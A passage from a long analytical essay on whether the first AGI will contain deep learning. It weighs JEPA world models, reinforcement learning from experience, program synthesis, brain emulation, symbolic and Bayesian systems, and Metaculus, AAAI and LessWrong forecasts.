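| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These results required some human help. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied photographs of two intermediate stages, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

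*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested V-JEPA 2's planner without the intermediate photographs, and it failed every pick-and-place trial. To fetch a cup, the arm must first make the scene look less like the final picture, but the planner only chooses movements that bring the scene closer to that picture. Adding a second predictor, which looks further ahead and sets intermediate goals, raised success to 70% with the cup and 60% with the box, over 50 trials each. π0.5, a robot model built on a vision-language model, succeeded 68% of the time with the cup and 36% with the box. It was given its goals in words and had been trained on far more data. The technology that LeCun criticises therefore did about as well with the cup, but worse with the box.

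The newest version comes partly from LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) gave each level of the planner its own learned representation. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot succeeded 18% of the time with one level and 73% with three. The higher levels tracked the robot's position and dropped the details of its legs, which change too fast to predict far ahead.

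The researchers also tested which part of the design mattered. When a single-level planner scored its plans with the top level's representation, it succeeded only 22% of the time. A three-level planner that used the same representation at every level did little more than half as well as the full system. So the large gain came from combining shorter stages with more abstract representations. On a block-pushing task, however, a three-level planner did poorly, probably because the short recordings left too little training data. For real robots, the researchers only compared the method's plans with recordings, and no physical robot carried out the plans.

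*LeWAM* (2026), another JEPA, adds a network that proposes actions directly. Compared with earlier JEPA planners, it raised the success rate from 28.6% to 89.7% on object-handling tasks and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks.

All these systems pass the presence test, since their encoders and predictors are deep networks. V-JEPA 2's planner is an ordinary search procedure, but without the networks it could not estimate what an action would do or how close the result would be to the goal. Engineers could replace the networks with a physics simulator and exact measurements of every object. That works in a factory where the objects are known, but not in a kitchen with unfamiliar objects.

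An experiment by Assran and colleagues shows how much the choice of network matters. When they replaced the planner's world model with Nvidia's video generator Cosmos, success at placing the cup in one laboratory fell from 80% to zero. Cosmos took four minutes per move even with a tenth as many candidate actions, so both its slowness and its predictions contributed to the drop. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, cites similar evidence that JEPA plans well because it takes actions as input and predicts representations instead of pixels.

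AMI Labs is a long-term bet on this approach. When it raised $1.03 billion, it had no product or research result of its own, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said that the company "starts with fundamental research", according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. A rival, World Labs, does generate images, and its September 2026 model is also a transformer, according to World Labs' *Atlas* (2026). Both companies therefore use deep networks, though they disagree about what the networks should predict.

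The main reply to LeCun is that predicting words well has already forced LLMs to form complex representations, as Transformer points out. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also show that an LLM can explore and plan in unfamiliar games. LeCun's argument has more support in physical settings, where LLMs have done badly at household tasks such as loading a dishwasher. But the evidence for JEPA comes mostly from simulations and from experiments with single objects on a table, and V-JEPA 2 needed an attached LLM to answer questions about videos.

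### Learning from experience

Silver objects to relying on human data for an AI's knowledge. He told *Wired* that such data was like a fossil fuel, a shortcut that would run out, whereas a system that learned for itself had a renewable source, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*. His best evidence is AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games and easily beat an earlier version that was first trained on them. A system that acts can also discover mistakes that people share, which a model would absorb by learning to predict what they write.

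In April 2025, Silver and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, predicted that a new generation of agents would become superhuman mainly by learning from experience. They expected this experience to eventually provide far more data than people have produced. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, these agents would use world models to predict the consequences of their actions and keep adapting for months or years.

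One of the basic methods, temporal difference learning, shows how a system can learn before it knows the final result:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the learner's estimate of future reward from situation s. After one action, it receives reward r and reaches situation s′. The factor γ sets how much later rewards count, and η sets the size of the correction. Suppose a game player estimates its chance of winning at 0.5, makes a move, and then estimates it at 0.9. With no reward yet, γ at 1 and η at 0.1, the first estimate rises to 0.54, so the player learns without waiting for the game to end.

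This formula doesn't require a neural network. In a small game, V could be a table with one entry for each position. But an ARC-AGI-3 screen has 4,096 cells in 16 colours, which allows about 10⁴⁹³² different screens. A learner will never see more than a tiny fraction of them, so it has to treat similar screens alike. Deep networks learn to do this from raw input, while the older alternative requires people to choose the important features for each problem. Without deep networks, reinforcement learning would still work, but mostly on small or carefully prepared problems.

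Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that three of its new recruits had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that used deep networks to play the video game StarCraft II at the level of the best human players. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reports that the company will build its "superlearners" on Nvidia's newest graphics processors, the usual hardware for training large networks. This is strong circumstantial evidence that the company's system will pass the presence test, but it isn't proof, because the company works in secret.

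Sutton is more open about his methods. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that LLMs account for roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed believe that the world is too complex for any model to capture in advance, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. They want to build a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

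Their starting point is continual backpropagation, an adjustment to the usual training method. Sutton and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2024, after finding that networks can gradually lose the ability to learn. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a network with no hidden layers. Continual backpropagation largely prevented this loss by repeatedly giving new random weights to a few neurons that were contributing little.

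Sutton now calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 experiment measured how well the network learned each new task, not how well it remembered the old ones, so it doesn't support that claim. Either way, a system trained with this method contains a deep network by any of the usual definitions, including LeCun's.

The main difficulty for both companies is finding something to reward. A game of Go has a winner, but there is no comparable score for running a hospital or writing a good history book. Learning from experience can also be slow. Transformer notes that Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation, whereas a person can learn to drive in about 50 hours. Even AlphaStar learned from records of human games before it began to improve by playing.

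LLM developers can also adopt the approach and keep their head start by training on human text first and on experience afterwards, as they already do with reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that many researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind still see a lot of potential in LLMs. If the two approaches merge, the result will include deep learning.

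### Programs that networks help to find

Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, argues that gradient descent gives a network a smooth approximation of its training examples. The approximation works well only for new cases that resemble those examples. A short program can generalise much further. For example, a program that sorts lists works for lists of any length, and a person can often infer such a rule from two or three examples. In his view, intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills efficiently, so a large store of existing skills is poor evidence of it.

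**Program synthesis** searches for a program that turns the example inputs into the example outputs. The search is hard because there are so many candidates. With 100 basic operations, there are 10 billion possible five-step programs. If a neural network can narrow each step to the ten most promising operations, only 100,000 remain. The search then runs these programs on the examples and keeps one that gets them all right. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the company Ndea in 2025 to combine deep learning and program search in this way.

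The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles offer a rough test of how well Chollet's method would work without a deep network. The 2020 winner, which had no deep network, solved about 20%. In June 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt solved 50% by having OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each puzzle and using the puzzle's examples to choose among them. The two results come from different sets of puzzles, and an LLM that writes whole programs does more than Chollet's method requires. Still, they suggest that a system without the network would solve far fewer puzzles but would still solve some. FunSearch gave a similar result when its developers replaced the LLM with random changes to the code.

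But networks now seem to do much of this searching themselves. When OpenAI's o3 did well on Chollet's puzzles in December 2024, he suggested that it was searching through possible solutions written in ordinary language. Two years later, Astra wrote its own maze solver during an ARC-AGI-3 game. Chollet could answer that these models still use far more data and computation than a person does. That would be a good reason to prefer his design, but his design also includes a deep network.

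### A learning algorithm like the brain's

Byrnes goes further than the other critics in expecting AGI to need a learning algorithm that nobody has yet discovered. In his account, most of the human cortex starts life almost blank and learns to predict the world by a single general method. Older parts of the brain, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply inborn rewards for things such as food and company. The brain uses its predictions to select actions likely to be rewarding, and it never stops learning.

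Byrnes's best argument starts from the fact that people with essentially the same brains invented farming, writing and computers without examples to copy. The human genome is too small to contain much of that knowledge, so he concludes that the learning algorithm that produced it must be fairly simple. LLMs, by contrast, get most of their ability from text that people have already written. An LLM that had never seen any language would not start speaking one. Byrnes suspects that the right algorithm could learn to perform at human level on a single gaming graphics card.

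Critics doubt several of these steps. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to tune the brain, and a short description in the genome can still be very hard to find. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for over a century without finding such an algorithm. Others think the cortex does roughly what transformers do, which is build a large predictive model, and that LLMs mainly lack the brain's other parts. The language example is also weaker than it looks, because in 2017 Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel put small networks in a shared simulated world, and the networks developed signals with consistent meanings without seeing any human language.

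There is no working system to test, so Byrnes's only proof that the approach can work is the brain. The result of the presence test depends on what the missing algorithm turns out to be. If it trains a many-layered artificial network, it counts as deep learning in the broad sense, but it meets LeCun's definition only if it uses gradients. If the cortex turned out to work by building explicit hypotheses and weighing their probabilities, engineers might copy the method in software with no neural network.

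### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012 with the image network AlexNet, and later became OpenAI's chief scientist. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Transformer quotes him as saying that now "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

Sutskever's reason, which he gave in a November 2025 interview with Patel, is that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who does well at competitive programming after practising for 10,000 hours. A second student does well after only 100 hours and will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks laboratories train models like the first student, on huge numbers of problems similar to the tests. This could explain why a model that scores very well on a benchmark still makes simple mistakes in practical work.

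The highest score on Epoch's index kept rising in 2026, after his age of scaling ended, and LLMs still set the records. But part of that rise came from new training methods, so it does not show that scaling alone was enough.

Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The Decoder reports only that the company is exploring new approaches beyond LLMs. Its architecture, training methods and performance are not public, so neither the presence test nor the removal test can be applied. Sutskever's career and his reference to big computers suggest that the company probably uses deep networks, but counting it as evidence for the component claim means relying on his past work.

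### Which programmes could do without deep networks

| Programme | Does it contain deep networks? | What would remain without them? |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA (AMI Labs) | Yes, as encoders and predictors | A planner that can't predict the results of actions |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Almost certainly, but unconfirmed | Reinforcement learning for small problems |
| Oak Lab | Yes, if it uses continual backpropagation | Reinforcement learning for small problems |
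| Guided program synthesis (Ndea) | Yes, to guide the search | A slower search that solves fewer problems |
| Byrnes's brain-like AGI | Depends on an undiscovered algorithm | Unknown |
| Safe Superintelligence | Probably, but undisclosed | Unknown |

AMI Labs, Oak Lab and Ndea reject LLMs as a complete route to AGI but keep deep learning. If any of them builds the first AGI with its present design, deep learning will be part of it, even though today's leading companies backed the wrong kind of network.

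Program synthesis and brain-like AGI could more plausibly lead to an AGI without deep learning. Program search already works to some extent without a neural network, so a much better way of choosing which programs to try could make the network unnecessary. Byrnes's route to brain-like AGI depends on a discovery that might or might not meet the definition of deep learning.

The popularity of deep networks among these critics is weaker evidence than the long list suggests, because LeCun, Silver and Sutskever all made their names with deep learning, and investors backed them partly for that reason. Their choices show what deep learning experts would try next if LLMs stalled. Researchers who never adopted deep networks would be more likely to propose a design without them.

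## Weighing the routes that leave deep learning out

Deep learning will be absent from the first AGI only if a system with no trained deep network in it, even for vision or speech, reaches AGI before any system that has one. A route that leaves deep learning out therefore has to be feasible and also produce AGI before the LLMs, world models and hybrids, which have far more money and researchers. A design without deep learning that succeeded five years after the first AGI might be the better machine, but it would not change the answer.

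### Copying a human brain

Whole brain emulation would reproduce a brain in software, neuron by neuron. Nobody would need to know how intelligence arises from the neurons, as long as the copy worked like the original. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this as a route that doesn't depend on advances in machine learning. Researchers would preserve a brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each one. They would trace every neuron through the images to produce a connectome, a complete wiring map. They would then add equations for how the neurons and connections behave, and run the network on a computer with a real or simulated body.

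Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, require an emulation to behave as it does for the same underlying reasons as the original brain. They contrast this with an LLM trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style well but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

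So far, researchers have complete maps only of small nervous systems.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | About ten complete maps | Basic movement in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, checking under way | Some visual reflexes |
| Fruit fly | About 166,000, with nerve cord | Complete for both sexes | Circuits for feeding and grooming |
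| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Feasibility tests with simplified neurons |

The largest finished map covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. HHMI Janelia announced it in October 2025 in *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system*, and *Cell* published it in September 2026. The map contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons.

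Deep learning already does much of the mapping. Januszewski and Jain's group at Google uses flood-filling networks, which start from a single pixel and find all the others that belong to the same neuron. Together with faster microscopes, such methods have cut the cost of mapping a neuron from about $16,500 for the first roundworm map to about $100 for recent zebrafish projects. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that human checking of a mouse brain map would cost $7–21 billion, compared with $200–300 million for the imaging. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI methods have brought the two costs to about the same level. Without deep learning, a map of any mammal's brain might never be affordable. But the tracing networks would be used only to make the map, so they would not be part of the finished emulation.

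Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. A 2026 forum memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, estimates that the scanning alone would cost around $100 billion with current electron microscopes, or about $4 billion with a method that swells the tissue so cheaper optical microscopes can resolve the connections. The lower estimate assumes engineers can combine two techniques that so far work only separately.

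A map also leaves out much of what a simulation needs. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how a 2024 model of the fly brain got around this. In simplified form, each neuron received:

inputᵢ = g · (Aᵢ₁s₁ + Aᵢ₂s₂ + … + Aᵢₙsₙ)

Aᵢⱼ is the number of connections from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if they inhibit neuron i, and sⱼ is 1 when neuron j fires and 0 when it doesn't. A neuron fires once its accumulated input passes a threshold. The map supplied the values of A but not the strength of each connection, so the researchers used one constant, g, for the whole brain and found it by trial and error. They also gave every neuron the same electrical properties. The model still produced simple behaviours, which is encouraging for modelling fly brains. But Mineault cautions that fly brains vary little between individuals and that their wiring determines most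 of their function, whereas learning shapes much more of the mammalian cortex.

Learning is the largest unsolved problem in brain emulation. Most emulations keep their connection strengths fixed, so they might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but, like an LLM with frozen weights, could not form new memories. To model learning, researchers need to know how connections change over hours and days, but the methods that show a connection in enough detail destroy the tissue. Nobody has faithfully emulated even the roundworm, whose wiring scientists have known for about 40 years.

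In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had connected a complete emulation of a fly brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reports that the company planned to emulate a mouse within two years. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks how the brain model could control the body when it seemed to have no equivalent of a spinal cord. The company's own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the fly a work in progress. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports that the company had used deep reinforcement learning to help join the parts.

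A brain emulation can still use deep learning to fill gaps in the biological data. Some of the fly demonstrations that spread online in September 2026 used backpropagation to adjust the connectome, or put a trained network on top of it. The Transmitter quotes a researcher who found that such training can reproduce a fly's behaviour "really well" even when the model is biologically unrealistic. If engineers set most of a human emulation's connection strengths by gradient descent, the result would be a deep network with a brain's wiring diagram. An emulation is free of deep learning only if its connection strengths come from measurements or known biological rules.

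Human brain emulation may be decades away, and estimates of when it will arrive are very uncertain. Schons, quoted in the memo, suggests the late 2040s at a cost of tens of billions of dollars if researchers first emulate a smaller brain, but adds that it could take 20 to 50 years longer. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who wrote the first technical roadmap, gave roughly a 50% chance by 2064. Fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem, so a large increase in funding could bring these dates forward.

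AI could also speed up the work, but chemical preparation, slicing and tests on mice take months however capable the AI is. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that emulation would take at least about a year even with help from an AGI. Any AI that could shorten the wait substantially would probably already be an AGI. The finished emulation would need 10,000–40,000 Nvidia H100 processors and cost $20,000–80,000 an hour to run. Emulation is therefore likely to produce the first AGI only if every other approach stalls for two decades or more.

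### Reasoning with explicit symbols

Symbolic systems store knowledge as statements that people can read, and they use rules to derive new ones. The computer scientist Pei Wang developed the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), one of the few symbolic systems that aim at general intelligence. Its logic is based on the assumption that a reasoner never has enough knowledge or time. *DriftScript* (2026) explains that NARS treats every belief as uncertain and open to revision, unlike classical logic, where one contradiction can make everything provable.

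NARS gives each statement two numbers, a frequency f and a confidence c:

f = w⁺ / w

c = w / (w + k)

Here w is the amount of evidence, w⁺ is the part that supports the statement, and k is a constant, usually 1. If the system has seen four birds and three could fly, "birds fly" has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. After 40 birds, of which 30 could fly, the frequency is the same but the confidence is about 0.98. Conclusions also have a frequency and a confidence. From "birds fly" (0.75, 0.8) and "robins are birds" (1, 0.9), NARS multiplies all four numbers to get a confidence of 0.54 that robins fly, so long chains of reasoning grow weaker unless new evidence supports them. The system works on the highest-priority items first, which lets it answer at any time.

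This design lets NARS learn a new fact from one example and trace every conclusion back to its evidence. But something else has to supply the statements it reasons from. In *Neurosymbolic hybrid approach to driver collision warning* (2022), NARS reasons from the type, position, speed and direction of each vehicle, which other software has to extract from the sensor data first. *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* (2021), which describes what may be the first use of NARS for visual reasoning in real time, combines NARS with learned lists of numbers that represent facts and their relations.

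Language raises the same difficulty. NARS reads a formal notation called Narsese, and *DriftScript* reports that its awkwardness has kept people outside a small community from using the system. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) presents a partly neural method for translating ordinary reasoning problems into Narsese. The method runs each translation and keeps it only if NARS reaches the known answer. This is a sensible way to build a reliable set of examples, but it can't check the translation of a problem whose answer is unknown.

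To reach AGI without deep learning, a symbolic system would have to turn raw images, speech and text into statements by itself. Symbolic projects have worked on this problem for decades, and LLMs solved much of it for text by learning from examples. A team with a very good symbolic reasoner would have a strong incentive to attach an existing neural network to it, making the system a hybrid.

OpenCog Hyperon, a project led by Goertzel, is designed to combine deep learning with other methods. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) rejects LLMs, and "anything centered on these", as too simple to reach human-level AGI. It proposes a broader architecture that learns by itself and from human teachers. The parts of this architecture share a large store of linked knowledge, the Atomspace, which programmers work with in a language called MeTTa. In an announcement from the ASI Alliance, however, Goertzel lists deep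 neural networks first among the methods that developers can combine in Hyperon, ahead of logic and evolutionary learning. The announcement also reports that the Atomspace and MeTTa have become fast and scalable, but these improvements to the tools don't show how intelligent the system is. If Hyperon becomes the first AGI in the form Goertzel describes, deep learning will probably be part of it.

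### Bayesian models that learn without gradients

AXIOM is better evidence that a system can learn from raw images without deep learning. Researchers at the company VERSES built it on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent keeps a model of its surroundings and acts to reach its preferred outcomes and reduce its uncertainty. Earlier systems of this kind usually needed people to design a model for each task. *AXIOM* (2025) describes a single design that learned ten simple video games.

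The system consists of four models. The first groups the pixels of each frame into objects, each with a position, colour and shape. The second sorts the objects into types. The third holds a set of simple movements, such as falling or sliding, and predicts an object's next state, x, by a linear rule:

xₜ₊₁ = Dxₜ + b

Each movement has its own D and b. The fourth model learns when an object switches from one movement to another, for example when a ball hits a paddle, and which events bring a reward.

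All four models start small and grow. In simplified form, AXIOM assigns an observation y to an existing component m if:

p(y | m) ≥ α · p₀(y)

The left side is the probability that the component gives to the observation, and p₀ is the probability under a new, empty component. If α is 0.1 and p₀ is 0.02, AXIOM adds a component only when every existing one gives the observation a probability below 0.002. Every 500 frames, it tries to merge components that make similar predictions, which turns single events into general rules. For example, if AXIOM has lost a point each time a ball hit the bottom of the screen in a few places, it can then predict the same loss anywhere along the bottom edge. To choose an action, it simulates many possible sequences of actions and picks the one with the best combination of expected reward and information gained.

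The researchers compared AXIOM with two deep reinforcement learning systems known for learning from little data, BBF and DreamerV3. Each system played 10,000 steps of each game, and the table gives the average total reward over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
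| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM had the best average in six games, tied for the best in two and came last in Cross and Drive, although its developers wrote that it did at least as well as both rivals in every game. Its lead in Bounce and Impact is small compared with the variation between runs, but its lead in Gold and Hunt is very large. AXIOM had at most 1.6 million parameters, while BBF had 6.5 million and DreamerV3 had 420 million.

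The test suited AXIOM unusually well. AXIOM's developers created the games, with help from an LLM, and filled them with single-coloured objects that move smoothly and seldom interact, as the system assumes objects do. The limit of 10,000 steps also favours a fast learner, and the deep networks improved with more practice in the games where they had seemed to play at random. A version of AXIOM with a manually set interaction distance between objects beat both rivals in all ten games, but people had to tune that distance for each game.

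The developers acknowledge that they engineered these assumptions by hand. Their future goals include Atari games, which deep networks were already playing in 2015, and Minecraft. AXIOM would next have to discover what to treat as an object in cluttered scenes, and then handle things that don't behave like objects, such as language or a company's accounts. So far, it shows that a system can learn quickly in a simple world without deep learning, but it doesn't show that AGI can be built without it.

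### A method that nobody has found yet

The first AGI might also use a method that doesn't exist yet. Deep learning's history is a reason to take this seriously, because neural networks were a minority interest for much of the time before 2012. Someone who judged the routes to AGI by their results in 2005 would have underrated deep learning, which now leads.

A new method would need time to catch up with deep learning. Five years passed between AlexNet and the transformer, and almost six more before GPT-4. During those years, developers improved the chips, software and training data along with the networks. A method discovered in 2027 could use today's computers, but it would compete with systems that already read, write code and solve research problems. Its chances of reaching AGI first therefore depend heavily on how long deep learning remains short of it.

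To leave deep learning out, a new method would also have to be better at nearly everything. If it excelled at reasoning but was poor at vision, its developers could add a trained vision network much faster than they could invent a replacement. And if it learned by adjusting many layers of connections, as Byrnes's brain-like algorithm might, it could count as deep learning after all. If a system without neural networks learned from raw text to follow unfamiliar written instructions, that would be an early sign that a new method could succeed alone, since every leading general system depends on that ability.

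### When deep learning designs its successor

LLMs could also design a machine that contains no deep learning. AlphaEvolve did this on a very small scale when it produced the scheduling rule that Google preferred to a deep network. Similar reasons might lead a far more capable system to replace deep networks in general.

*For the Record*, an anonymous forum post from early 2023, makes a similar prediction about superintelligence, which it defines by feats such as launching colony ships to other galaxies at 90% of the speed of light. Its weak thesis is that deep learning, including future architectures, will not be enough to create a superintelligence. Its strong thesis is that the first superintelligence will not contain any deep learning. Under the post's rule, a superintelligence that used a few neural layers to process images would refute the strong thesis, but one that only ran on chips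 deep networks had helped to design would not.

The post makes a clear prediction but gives almost no argument for it, and its writer says it isn't meant to convince anyone. One commenter gave the strong thesis a probability below 15%. Another objected that the definition of deep learning was too narrow, and that any intelligent system would have to adjust large networks of interactions in some way. A definition that broad would make it nearly certain that the first AGI will include deep learning, but only because almost every conceivable learner would count.

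The most useful reply is that people will probably build only AGI, because it is easier than superintelligence, and that AGIs will build superintelligence. Those AGIs would have reason to wait, since they too could lose control of a superintelligence, and they might spend a couple of years running at scale without changing their design much. If so, the strong thesis could be true of the first superintelligence even though the first AGI was a deep network.

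The designed machine can be the *first* AGI only if its designer isn't one. This is possible because AI abilities are uneven. An LLM might be brilliant at inventing algorithms but unable to learn after deployment, and could then design a system without that weakness. A demanding definition of AGI, such as Hassabis's, leaves room for very capable designers that don't qualify, but under a less demanding one the designer would probably count as an AGI before it finished the design.

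The designer would also have to abandon neural networks completely, even though laboratories now use their models to improve such networks. No published example, including AlphaEvolve's narrow programs, comes close to a general system of this kind. An LLM writing a program with broad knowledge but no neural network would need another way to store and use what LLMs keep in billions of weights.

If a deep network designed the first AGI but the finished machine ran without one, the machine would fail the presence and removal tests, and deep learning's share of the machine's work would be zero. This would be true even if the network had filled the machine's database with millions of facts. But if the machine had to call the network whenever it needed to read a document or recognise a face, the network would be part of the running system. The machine would then pass the presence test, and it would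 also pass the removal test unless another program could read documents and recognise faces well enough.

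## Reading the surveys, prediction platforms and named forecasts

In November 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was a 95% chance that the first AGI will be based on deep learning. Earlier that year, 76% of the researchers who answered a survey question thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A person could consistently give both answers, because the Metaculus question is about what the first AGI will be based on, while the survey question was about whether scaling up current approaches would be enough to produce it. Most published forecasts are about what will be enough, so only a few bear directly on the probability that deep learning will play a part.

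### Forecasts that deep learning will be included

Barnett opened the Metaculus question *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* in June 2020, when GPT-3 was new. By November 2025, 274 people had made forecasts. Their 95% forecast covers both an AGI made entirely of deep networks and one that also has other important parts, so it combines the sufficiency claim with most of the component claim. The looser wording, "part of", should get a probability at least as high.

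The forecasters disagreed a good deal, which the median doesn't show. In October 2024, the median across 267 forecasters was 95.0%, but the mean was only 84.8%. A forecast of 5% lowers the median no more than a forecast of 90% does, but it lowers the mean much more. If all the forecasts were weighted equally, the lower half must have averaged between about 70% and 75%, since the upper half were all at 95% or above.

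That could happen if most people in the lower half were mildly doubtful, or if a few were very doubtful. For example, if 85% of forecasters answered 95% and the other 15% answered 27%, the median and mean would match those Metaculus displayed. Using the mean instead of the median raises the chance left for alternatives to deep learning from 5% to about 15%.

Neither average is clearly better. Careless and old answers affect the mean, but the median can fail to reflect the views of a well-informed minority. Some of the forecasts are probably old, since only seven people joined between October 2024 and November 2025. The median stayed at 95% over those 13 months. Perhaps few forecasters changed their minds in response to the new models of that period, or most never came back to the question.

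Forecasters have little reason to return to the question, because it closes on 30 December 2099 and resolves two days later, although an undisputed AGI could settle it much sooner. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2060 gains almost nothing by thinking hard about it now. The delay may also favour high answers. If LLMs reach AGI soon, people who answered 95% will get credit quickly, but a symbolic system or a brain emulation would probably take decades, so sceptics of deep learning would have to wait much longer.

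Forecasts on two other Metaculus questions are broadly consistent with the 95%. On one, the community gave a 1% chance that human brain emulation will be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence. That leaves about 4% for all other routes without deep learning, including symbolic systems and undiscovered methods. On the other, 61 forecasters gave Alphabet a 34.6% chance of developing the first AGI, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. These three companies, which together received 74%, all build their leading systems from deep networks. Different people answered each question, so the figures need not fit together exactly.

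### Forecasts that it will be enough

The survey with the 76% result comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. AAAI (2025) combined the views of a panel of 24 experienced researchers with a survey of 475 people. About a fifth of respondents were students. Two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. According to The Decoder, AAAI (2025) describes serious weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning, memory for past episodes and causal reasoning.

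The AGI question was about "current AI approaches". Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* described it as asking whether neural networks alone would be enough, and others have summarised it as a verdict on LLMs. These are different claims. If a laboratory reached AGI with a new kind of neural network that learns continually, the sceptics about current approaches would have been right, even though neural networks alone were enough. The 76% is therefore not the share of researchers who think AGI needs something other than a neural network.

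The AAAI survey also asked what minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least 50%, including 24.8% who said 75% or more. The other 38.2% said 25% or less. Slightly over 55% of respondents, roughly 260 people, chose to answer questions on reasoning, so the 61.8% represents about 160 people, a third of everyone who took part.

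It is hard to know what the respondents meant by 50%, because they had no finished system in which to measure each part's share of the work. An LLM that writes and runs a program might seem half symbolic to one person and almost entirely neural to another. Even a person who said 75% left a quarter for other techniques. In the same part of the survey, 76.9% rated combining learning with reasoning at six or seven on a seven-point scale of importance. Many of these researchers evidently doubt the sufficiency claim and want hybrids, which supports the component claim as long as the learning part is a deep network.

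An older poll divided the possibilities more carefully. In November 2020, *AGI Predictions* (2020) asked readers of LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, to give the probabilities that AGI would come from deep learning with small variations, after one to three more insights as important as deep learning, or only after more than three. The example of a small variation was a later GPT model with reinforcement learning and more scale, which fairly describes today's leading LLMs.

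Many participants apparently expected AGI to need more insights of that importance, since one commenter was surprised at how many did. Another commenter asked what would count as such an insight. The commenter's examples included a successor to backpropagation, a replacement for the standard artificial neuron, and a full brain simulation, while a solution to adversarial examples would be a smaller advance. Someone who expected one to three more insights might have been imagining an improved deep network or a copied brain. The answers therefore don't show whether participants accepted the component claim or thought deep learning was dispensable.

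The poll was also informal. Any reader could vote, and could see earlier voters' names and answers first. One participant said he had tried not to be swayed too much by the others. Another, challenged about his answers on AI risk, said he had answered quickly and intuitively and could easily have made a mistake.

In a later forum debate, one participant gave about a 65% chance that, if AGI arrives before 2035, LLMs will basically scale to AGI and be the key method. He counted LLMs that learn by reinforcement on practical tasks. He said that he had not thought the figure through very well, but could hardly imagine going above 90% or below 30%. Another participant replied that 2030 or 2032 would be a better cut-off, because computing power must grow more slowly after that and new text for training will be running out. This participant thought that if LLMs have not automated AI research by then,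 AGI probably needs a new method.

The 65% is higher than an unconditional estimate would be because it is conditional on AGI arriving early, which leaves other methods little time to catch up. The remaining 35% includes cases where another kind of deep network could lead to AGI, so it is not a forecast against deep learning. The table compares how five imaginary first AGIs would count under each of the four forecasts.

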